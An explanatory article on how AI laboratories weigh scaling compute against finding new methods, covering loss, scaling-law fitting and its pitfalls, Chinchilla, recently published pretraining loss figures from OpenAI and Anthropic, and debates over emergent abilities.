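# How research organisations decide whether to build their strategy around scaling compute

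## What it means to organise research around compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) model, measured in arithmetic operations. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic owe much of their recent progress to applying more compute to methods they already had. Each still has to decide how to divide money, staff and hardware between building larger versions of known methods and finding new ones. A laboratory has a compute-centred strategy when it expects most of its progress to come from applying more compute to known methods, and organises its money and staff to supply that compute.

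The decision is hard mainly because an organisation has to spend the money before it can get the best evidence. The surest way to learn what a model ten times larger can do is to build one.

### How a model learns from text

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Given the words "She put the ice cream in the freezer so that it would not", it assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Before training, it gives "melt" about the same probability as "Tuesday", but after training it might give "melt" a probability of one half.

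Loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single word it is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that in fact followed. If *p* was 1/2, the loss is 1 bit; if it was 1/8, the loss is 3 bits; a model that was certain and right scores 0. Researchers average this over a large body of text that the model has not seen. (In practice models predict fragments of words, known as tokens, but the arithmetic is the same.)

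The model turns its input into a prediction through a long chain of multiplications and additions involving its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training means running text through the model, computing the loss, shifting each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, and repeating with the next batch. Pretraining is the first and usually the broadest stage of training, and for GPT-3 it used mostly text from the internet. More parameters mean more arithmetic per word, so the compute for a training run grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, leaves the parameters unchanged and costs little each time. The independent writer Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, quotes OpenAI's figure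 that GPT-3 uses about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents of electricity, to generate 100 pages of output.

Branwen's essay explains why training a model to predict text might produce intelligence, using rough figures for the loss per character. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. A model that has learned how often each letter and space occurs gets to about 5, and one that can spell and punctuate gets to 3 or 4. Learning which words tend to appear together brings the loss below 3, and at around 2 the sentences begin to make sense. Further gains are tiny and take a lot of compute. Choosing between "he" and "she" at random, when the name in the sentence settles the matter, adds less than 0.02 bits per character, though any human reader would notice the error. People reach about 0.7 bits. Branwen attributes the gap between a good model and that figure to all the cases where only an understanding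 of causes, or of what someone else is thinking, would help predict the next word. A model that closed the gap would need something equivalent to that understanding.

### Chips, researchers and time

Scaling and the search for new methods compete for chips, researchers and time. In a 2024 study of what frontier models cost to develop, Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, attributed 47–67% of the cost to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and the small remainder to energy. Unlike spending on chips and salaries, the opportunity cost of time does not appear in an organisation's accounts, and it is harder to estimate. A cluster that is busy for months with one pretraining run cannot test anything else of that size, and a rival who starts later gets newer chips and better algorithms. Epoch AI has used this opportunity cost to estimate how long a training run can sensibly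 last.

No laboratory puts all its research compute into final training runs. Even OpenAI, the company most closely associated with scaling, spent only about a tenth of its 2024 research compute budget on the runs that produced its released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these runs, including the one for GPT-4.5, made up about $500 million of a total of around $5 billion. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their research compute when they went public, spent 22.6% and 12.3% on final runs. The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models. Final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

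Some of the other nine tenths goes to new ideas, but much of it goes to making the big run safe to start. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling reinforcement learning at Anthropic, as saying of such experiments that "you want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing" before the large spend. These experiments test new ideas and prepare for scaling at the same time, so the compute can't be neatly divided between the two. A lab that runs too few of them may get less from its big run. Transformer also describes Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. It had more pretraining data than any other model up to then, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

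A laboratory also has to choose what to scale. It can put more compute into pretraining or into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training procedure shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. It can also spend more compute when the model answers, by letting it reason at length or try many solutions and keep the best. A laboratory can therefore use less compute in one place while using more overall. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 had. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI had yet to work out how to scale the stages after pretraining productively, and that market pressure left little time for a larger run. Over the same period, OpenAI's spending on research compute went from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the smaller final run did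 not mean that the company was retreating from scale.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for organising research around compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short blog post by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform, by a large margin, methods that build in human knowledge of a problem.

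His cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, search also beat encoded human knowledge in Go, this time combined with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, statistical models that did far more computation beat entries that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

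Sutton's explanation is partly about the length of research projects. Over a few years, the compute available to a researcher hardly changes, so adding human knowledge is the surest way to get a better result, and it is satisfying. Over a slightly longer period, compute becomes far cheaper, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way because it has complicated the method and researchers who spent years on it are slow to abandon it. Sutton grants that adding knowledge and making use of more compute need not conflict in principle, but time spent on one is not spent on the other. He names two families of method that seem to improve with compute without limit: learning, which uses compute in training, and search, which can also use it when choosing a move or an answer.

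Sutton's essay gives less guidance on how to divide a budget than its reputation suggests. He chose fields in which computation had won, and doesn't count the general methods that used a lot of compute and achieved little. People also built convolution (applying the same small filter at every position in an image) and certain invariances into the vision networks he praises. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a reply, *A Better Lesson* (2019), within a week.

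Laboratories are also increasing compute much faster than the trend Sutton relies on. That trend is Moore's law, or more broadly the falling price of a unit of computation, and a researcher only has to wait to benefit from it. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, whereas Moore's law in its usual form, a doubling every two years, comes to about 1.4-fold a year. Most of the difference comes from companies spending more. *The Bitter Lesson* does not address whether it pays to buy compute that far ahead of falling prices.

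### The strong and weak scaling hypotheses

In the months after GPT-3 appeared, Branwen turned the historical pattern into a prediction. The strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a scalable architecture, a network design they can apply fairly uniformly to many kinds of data, they can simply train ever larger networks. Under this hypothesis, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge without anyone designing it, because it is the easiest way for the network to do well on all the tasks and data at once.

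The weak scaling hypothesis also gives compute a large role. On this view, general intelligence needs a number of distinct algorithms, for things like exploration, long-term memory and modelling the world, which researchers must find piece by piece and can then scale up. Large computers matter chiefly as "a more powerful tool with which to hunt for the right algorithms", a phrase Branwen quotes. Branwen attributed this position to DeepMind, based on an outsider's reading of the company.

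Both camps want large computers, then, and both accept that somebody had to invent the network design in the first place. They disagree about how many more inventions of that order are still needed. If the answer is none, or one or two, the next hundred million dollars should go into a bigger run and the best researchers should be making it work. If it is a dozen, a bigger version of today's method will level off, and the researchers are better employed elsewhere. The amount of compute a laboratory uses does not reveal which answer it believes. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained by self-play and announced in 2017, took an estimated 1,860 petaflop/s-days, already half of what GPT-3 would take. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day, or about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.)

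Branwen thought the strong hypothesis "difficult to prove in advance rather than as a fait accompli", and the essay lists several ways it could fail. The world might not contain enough text for a model to learn from rare cases of reasoning. The necessary model might be impossibly large. The architecture might saturate, or the model might keep absorbing facts without developing anything like abstraction. Any of these problems could stay hidden until somebody trained a larger model than anyone had tried, so a sceptic in 2019 could accept every existing result and still decline to fund the next training run. Even Branwen, who supported the hypothesis, had half expected the gains to be tailing off by 100 billion parameters.

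The gains from scaling did not tail off. OpenAI's researchers had used fitted formulas called scaling laws to forecast the trend in loss from smaller models, and GPT-3's loss stayed on that trend. But Branwen could not find anyone who had predicted, in numbers, the abilities that came with that loss. The claim that the benefits of scaling can't be proved in advance therefore looks much weaker for loss than for what a model can do.

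The other half of Branwen's claim is that people accept scaling once somebody has done it. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen's 2022 follow-up, recalls that people first responded to the GPT-3 paper mostly by scoffing at the waste. Half a year later the paper had won a best-paper award, and researchers were saying they had seen it coming. By 2022 Google Brain and DeepMind were prioritising scaling, and critics had moved on to calling it mere engineering. This account should carry limited weight because Branwen is a partisan. It is also somewhat at odds with Branwen's 2020 forecast that few organisations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, much less start an arms race.

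### The price of finding out

If only a finished model can settle the question, an organisation has to pay for a full training run to get the answer. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, or 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Branwen puts the cost at roughly $5 million at list prices for rented cloud computers, excluding the research that led up to the run. Many researchers already thought this extravagant. They thought it absurd to spend up to a hundredth of what the Manhattan Project cost, or around $280 million in today's money, on a successor a hundred times larger.

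The most expensive training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI estimates up to July 2026 that Dror Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*. These estimates are only loosely comparable with the $5 million figure for GPT-3, because they spread the purchase price of the hardware over its life and add energy, while the GPT-3 figure assumes rented hardware. Grok 4's training run, the largest for which Epoch AI lists a compute figure, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 1,600 times GPT-3's total. In its 2024 cost study, Epoch AI expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the growth trend continued.

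A final training run is also a small part of what a company commits once it builds its strategy around compute. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That spending covers the whole company, including the chips that serve its customers. OpenAI, according to Epoch AI, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly ten thousand times the estimated cost of training GPT-3.

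## What small training runs can predict about a large one

A laboratory considering a very large training run can first train a series of much smaller models, measure how fast the loss falls as compute grows, and extend the trend to the size of the large run. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss this way, from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But the same kind of extrapolation led laboratories, for about two years, to build models too large for the amount of text they trained on.

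### Fitting and extending the curve

The researchers first settle on a recipe: a network design, a mix of training text, a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and a procedure for adjusting the parameters. They keep the recipe the same in every run and change only the scale. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which accounts for its 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

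The same compute budget can train a small model on a lot of text or a large model on little text. At each of several budgets, researchers train models of different sizes and keep the one with the lowest loss. They plot these best runs with compute along the bottom and loss up the side, on logarithmic axes, so every tenfold increase takes up the same distance. A power law relating loss L to compute C, L = a × C^(−k), is then a straight line, because log L = log a − k × log C. The exponent k is the steepness of the line. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fits its curves this way, choosing the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The forecast for a larger run is the height of the line at that run's compute.

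For GPT-3 and its smaller relatives, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, give the formula

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

with C in petaflop/s-days. The loss here is in nats, which use the natural logarithm where bits use the logarithm to base 2; one nat is about 1.44 bits. At C = 3,640 the formula gives 1.73 nats per token. Researchers often quote the exponential of this number, which they call perplexity. For GPT-3 it is e^1.73, or about 5.7, so the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as an even choice among 5.7 tokens. With 1,000 times more compute, the formula gives a loss of 1.24 and a perplexity of about 3.5.

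The line is very shallow. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 10%, and halving the loss would take nearly two million times as much. A small error in the slope therefore matters a good deal. In the table below, the loss at GPT-3's compute is fixed at 1.73 and only the exponent changes.

| Exponent | Loss at 1,000 times GPT-3's compute | Compute needed for a loss of 1.24 |
|---|---|---|
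| 0.043 | 1.29 | about 2,200 times GPT-3's |
| 0.048 | 1.24 | 1,000 times GPT-3's |
| 0.053 | 1.20 | about 520 times GPT-3's |

The three forecasts of loss are within 0.09 of each other, but their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differ by more than a factor of four. A laboratory can therefore predict the loss of a planned run fairly well, but predict only poorly how much compute it must buy to reach a target loss.

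A pure power law also can't hold forever, because it takes the loss towards zero and no model could predict every next word with certainty. Many researchers therefore add a constant, L = a × C^(−k) + c, where c is the irreducible loss, a floor that remains however much compute goes into training. Small runs are a poor guide to where the floor is. Suppose, for illustration, that the floor for GPT-3's text is 1.0 nats, and draw a new curve with that floor, matching the original's height and slope at GPT-3's compute. At a tenth of GPT-3's compute, the two curves differ by less than 0.02 nats, which measurement noise could easily hide. At 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, the new curve gives 1.34 instead of 1.24, a bigger change than either of the altered exponents produced.

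### How well past forecasts did

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) showed the pattern across several fields in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. Working at the Chinese internet company Baidu, they shuffled each dataset and trained models on pieces of it, starting at around 0.1% of the whole and roughly doubling the amount each time. For each piece they searched for the model size that did best, then tested the best models on the same held-out data. The work took about 50 years of GPU time. In translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, error fell along a straight line as training data grew, with both plotted on logarithmic axes.

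The slope of the curve differed a lot between fields, with exponents of only 0.06 to 0.09 for language models and above 0.3 for image classifiers. Theorists had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1, so researchers had to measure the exponent for each kind of problem instead of deriving it. Hestness and colleagues also described a curve that bends at both ends. Image classifiers with too little data did no better than guessing, and with enough data the error should stop falling, although the team never saw this happen on a real task. A pilot run has to be big enough to get past the guessing stage before its loss is useful for forecasting.

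In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss follows power laws in model size, data and compute, with trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Their compute formula had an exponent of 0.050, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which collects such values from the literature. At GPT-3's compute, the 2020 formula gives a loss of about 1.76, against 1.73 from the later formula by Brown and colleagues. The two agree well, though the comparison is loose because the studies used different text. Brown and colleagues extended the earlier trend by two orders of magnitude and saw at most a slight departure from it.

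DeepMind's smaller models were a less reliable guide to the performance of Gopher, its model of 280 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) plots loss against model size, and the line is roughly straight from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, but Gopher was noticeably off it. The trend held on a collection of books but was far off on a set of article summaries, so a team that had tested on only one of these would have drawn the wrong general conclusion. DeepMind's researchers suggested that either they had trained Gopher too little or the power law was breaking down at that scale.

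These explanations have opposite implications for a laboratory deciding whether to keep scaling, and the graph alone can't show which is right. Hestness and colleagues had met a similar problem on a smaller scale. When their language models drifted off the line on the larger datasets, they attributed this to poor settings, and changing the batch size and learning rate usually closed much of the gap. Researchers can test such an explanation by training the model better and checking whether the loss returns to the line. Without that test, a sceptic could say that the power law is hard to refute, since researchers can always blame the training when a run falls short. DeepMind soon had evidence that inadequate training was at least a large part of the explanation for Gopher's results.

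The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller training runs. The company fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained by the same method with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured loss on code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training set. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using any partial results from it, and the final loss was very close to the prediction. Because a run of that size is too expensive to repeat with different settings, OpenAI had put a lot of effort into building training methods that behaved predictably across scales.

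OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss is good evidence that a well-prepared laboratory can predict its own models' loss across four orders of magnitude of compute. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could check the forecast, but OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, data or training compute. Companies also have little reason to publish forecasts that missed, so the published record probably makes the method look more reliable than it is.

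### Chinchilla and the balance between model size and text

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their scaling laws that, as the compute budget grows, the model should grow much faster than its training text, with the best number of parameters rising as C^0.73, where C is compute. A laboratory with 1,000 times more compute would make its model about 155 times larger and train it on only 6.5 times more text. GPT-3, for which OpenAI followed this advice, had fewer than two tokens of training text per parameter, and Gopher had about one.

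In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned earlier advice on how to divide compute between parameters and training text. They found that both should grow at the same rate, so 1,000 times more compute calls for about 32 times more of each. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most tasks and, because it was smaller, needed less compute to run.

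Both teams had trained many models and fitted their results carefully. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts how later researchers traced the disagreement to three details of method that affect small models most. The first is whether to count the embeddings, the parameters that turn each token into a list of numbers. They make up much of a tiny model and very little of a huge one, so leaving them out changes the slope of the fitted line. The second is the warm-up, an opening period of training with smaller adjustments. A warm-up of fixed length takes up a larger share of a short run than of a long one. The third is how well each team tuned its models at each size.

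The error did little harm to forecasts of loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports that nearly every study that fits a power law without a floor gets an exponent of about 0.05. This is probably because loss changes slowly around the best combination of model size and text, so a model with the wrong proportions is only slightly worse. But the error in the advice grows with the budget. A fit to small runs forecasts what the same recipe will produce at a larger size, so a laboratory can get exactly the loss it predicted from a recipe that wastes much of its compute. GPT-3's place on its trend line therefore didn't show that the line was the best available.

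One of Hoffmann's three methods was to fit a single formula to all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, the second term is the loss from having a finite model, and the third is the loss from having finite text. The formula implies that the best N for a compute budget C = 6ND grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which is the square root of C when α and β are equal. The loss above the floor then falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With DeepMind's published values, this exponent is about 0.154, three times the usual 0.05, but only because it excludes the floor. Ten times more compute would remove about 30% of the loss above the floor.

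The published values were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from one of the paper's graphs and fitted the formula again. DeepMind's constants matched the points poorly, disagreed with the results of its two other methods, and had error margins far too narrow for the number of runs. The new fit agreed with the other two methods, so the main advice still held, but the floor rose from 1.69 to about 1.82 nats. Both values are for DeepMind's text and tokenizer, so they don't rule out the 1.24 that the GPT-3 formula gives for OpenAI's. Outside researchers found this error in one of the field's most influential results two years after it came out, whereas a laboratory's internal fits get no such outside scrutiny.

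### How choices in the fitting change the answer

Chinchilla's history is not unusual. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that differences in the formula, training setup, evaluation and fitting procedure can lead to significantly different conclusions. Its researchers varied these choices on existing models and some of their own, and showed that the results were fragile. Many papers also omit details needed to reproduce the work. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the fitted law also depends on the range of compute and on which training curves researchers include.

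The most useful experiments on why small runs mislead come from Lourie and colleagues at Meta and New York University. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. For each size they tried many settings of the hyperparameters, the values researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. With 4 settings per size, no law was visible. With 16 they could not estimate one reliably, with 64 it was clear but gave weak predictions for the larger model, and with 256 it was accurate.

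Small models are more sensitive to their training settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team that tries only a few settings will therefore usually train its small models worse than its large ones, and this will partly determine the slope of the line fitted to the results. These results suggest that models below about 100 million parameters, which other researchers had concluded were too small to be informative, are informative only if a team trains hundreds of them. The compute required is manageable. When text and parameters grow in proportion, compute rises with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

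Even with tuning, predictions become less reliable the further they extend beyond the data. Lourie and colleagues drew several independent samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes and fitted a curve to each sample. The curves agreed closely near the data but spread apart further out, because each sample gave a different estimate of the floor. Far enough out, comparing two extrapolated curves amounts to comparing their estimated floors, which aren't reliable until the loss has begun to level off.

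Lourie and colleagues show how an extrapolation can depend on its assumptions, using the placement of normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a workable range. Designers can put these layers before or after each block of the network, and the field took nearly three years to settle on "before". "Before" also scaled better over the sizes that Lourie and colleagues trained. But when they let each design's loss level off at its own floor, the extrapolated curves crossed and "after" eventually appeared to win. When they fitted the same data with a common floor, "before" stayed ahead. They prefer "before" partly because it was easier to tune throughout, and they advise researchers to trust a fitted curve mainly near the data points used to fit it.

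This seems to conflict with OpenAI's accurate forecast for GPT-4 across a factor of 10,000 in compute, but OpenAI had some advantages. Its fitted models reached down to about a ten-billionth of GPT-4's compute, so although the extrapolation was long, the fit also covered a wide range. OpenAI was also predicting one number for one recipe, which is easier than ranking two recipes whose curves lie close together.

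### When the recipe changes

A scaling law goes out of date as methods improve. Hestness and colleagues found that better network designs moved the line down but left its slope unchanged. In their word-prediction tests, two quite different designs had nearly identical exponents, about 0.066. If that holds generally, the slope from old runs is still useful after a change of method, but the height is not, so the laboratory has to run its series of small models again.

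Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how far improvements in training text and model design have reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. They chose a public model design and a public collection of training text to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained the combinations with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ operations. Since loss is not comparable between models trained on different text, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a forecast based on the 2019 design and text would overstate the compute needed in 2025 by a factor of about 44.

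These runs used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute and their benchmark scores were noisy, so the size of the effect could be quite different at the frontier. But the result shows that "the recipe" includes the training text, which laboratories change often and say little about.

### OpenAI's loss figures from 2022 to 2026

Outsiders had no long series of losses from a leading laboratory until November 22, 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposes loss as a common measure that developers could use in shared safety standards, and gives OpenAI's figures as a first step. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested each model after pretraining, using the same held-out code from its codebase.

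GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI has since gone below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. (Code is more predictable than ordinary text, so these numbers are not comparable with GPT-3's 1.73.)

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots loss against release date and fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model. A forecaster who extended the earlier line from February to November 2026 would have expected a fall of less than 0.02, while the later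 line gives nearly 0.12.

The earlier line describes the changes poorly. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, roughly the total that 0.022 a year would give over the whole period, and most of the rest was nearly flat. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. It concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from the stages after pretraining. Anyone who could see only OpenAI's main releases up to GPT-5.2 might reasonably have decided that pretraining had reached its limit. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the new data as evidence from a closed laboratory that it had not.

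METR's graph doesn't show that the old scaling laws failed, because it plots loss against date, while those laws relate loss to compute. The GPT-3 exponent gives a rough estimate of how loss falls as compute grows, although it comes from different text and a different training recipe and ignores any floor on the loss. If compute grew fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a loss of 0.9 would fall by about 0.07 in the first year and by slightly less each year after that. OpenAI's loss fell at about a third of that rate before February 2026 and at more than twice that rate afterwards. Compute alone would explain the later pace only if OpenAI had increased it about 50-fold a year. Better methods or better text probably account for a large part of the change.

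*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, offers a plausible explanation for the sudden improvement. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. It applied its accumulated research all at once, then scaled up quickly on computing power it already had. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw does not claim to have proved this explanation, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

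The longer averages fit gw's account fairly well. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and November 2026, by which time OpenAI's model had reached 0.76, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year, somewhat less than the 0.07 that steady growth in compute would suggest. A delay followed by catching up would produce this pattern, but so would a lasting acceleration that had only just begun, and nine months of data is too little to distinguish them. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts for 2027, because the steep line should soon flatten if OpenAI was working through a backlog, but not if its methods are now improving faster.

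The measurements may also exaggerate the bend. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *Don't Worry About the Vase* reports a concern that the figures do not correct for this. Each longer token is harder to predict, so the change could have made the middle years look flatter than they were. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. The test text is all code, so adding more or better code to the training mix would lower this loss more than the loss on other text.

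A second laboratory, Anthropic, has since published its pretraining loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) released on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, but differences in tokenizers and test text make it hard to compare with OpenAI's. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki lists this difficulty among the measure's weaknesses, and that he also lists uncertainty about the lowest possible loss. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. Whether the next such drop in loss takes ten times more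 compute or a thousand times more depends partly on how close that range is to the lowest possible loss.

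## Why a lower loss does not show what a larger model can do

A laboratory that can forecast its next model's loss still has to guess what the model will be able to do. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Branwen asked what a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute and a forecast loss of 1.24 could do, and answered "I don't know". Researchers can now forecast scores on some tests, usually for models no more than a hundred times larger than the ones they have. Their forecasts are least accurate for abilities that no existing model has, which are often the reason for building a larger one.

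### What an average hides

Because loss is an average, a skill that is rarely needed has little effect on it. Guessing between "he" and "she" adds 1 bit of loss each time, but the choice comes up so rarely that the average in Branwen's example is under 0.02 bits per character. Mistakes that span several sentences add even less. Readers notice when a story describes a character as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead, but Branwen estimates that errors of this kind add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Even a very good forecast of total loss, accurate to within 0.01 bits, could not show whether the model had learned to keep track of which characters had died.

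Loss is nevertheless a good way to compare two models that learned from the same text. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on one mixture of English and Chinese and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly. Lourie and colleagues, in their work on small models, cite a later study that found the same across different network designs and even different tokenizers, as long as the training text stayed fixed.

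So a laboratory planning a cheaper model knows roughly what the model will be able to do if an earlier one reached the same loss, but it has no earlier model to go by when it aims for a record low loss.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores. In one example, a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3's smaller versions scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute. The score then jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations, in the version with 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped similarly, but only at about 10²³ operations.

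On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did substantially better. A sceptic who looked only at the smaller models in 2020 would have had good reason to say that scaling did not improve exam scores.

OpenAI's researchers drew that kind of conclusion about Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored no better than chance when given one example. The researchers suspected that the network design or the training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later scored well above chance with PaLM, a model of the same general type as GPT-3, trained with about eight times as much compute. More scale had been enough, but a laboratory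 that trusted the researchers' explanation would have assigned its staff to work on a new design.

Techniques can have thresholds too. Wei and colleagues describe a method of training models to follow written instructions. It made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse, and helped only when training used about 10²³ operations. A team that tried it in a small pilot run would have abandoned it. But other researchers soon made instruction training work in smaller models of a different design, so the threshold was specific to the original setup. Wei and colleagues also note that better data can make an ability appear at a smaller scale.

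These are selected cases. They come partly from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks from 450 researchers, and on most of those tasks scores rose smoothly with size, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*

### Whether the jumps come from the scoring

A score can jump suddenly even when the model improves gradually. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. Its chance of completing the task is then the single-step chance raised to the tenth power.

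| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

If a task has ten independent steps that must all be right, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 50% to 70% only raises its task score from 0.1% to about 3%. Going from 80% to 95% raises the score from 11% to 60%. Small test sets make the improvement look even more sudden, because a model that completes 0.1% of tasks will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten and so seem to have no ability.

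Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that this explains most of the reported jumps. They tested four models from the GPT-3 family on multiplication and addition. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models. When they gave the same answers partial credit, scores improved smoothly with model size. Using more test questions, they also found that the small models performed above chance even under the strict scoring.

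They then looked at the jumps that others had reported on BIG-bench. More than 92% occurred under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the target text, and the other gives a point only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. For LaMDA, jumps under the second rule disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. They also produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

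This is a strong argument against treating scores that stay at zero as proof that a model is learning nothing. Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated it. On six of their tasks, loss on the correct answer was already falling in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they pointed out that they couldn't use this to predict the scale at which the score would rise sharply.

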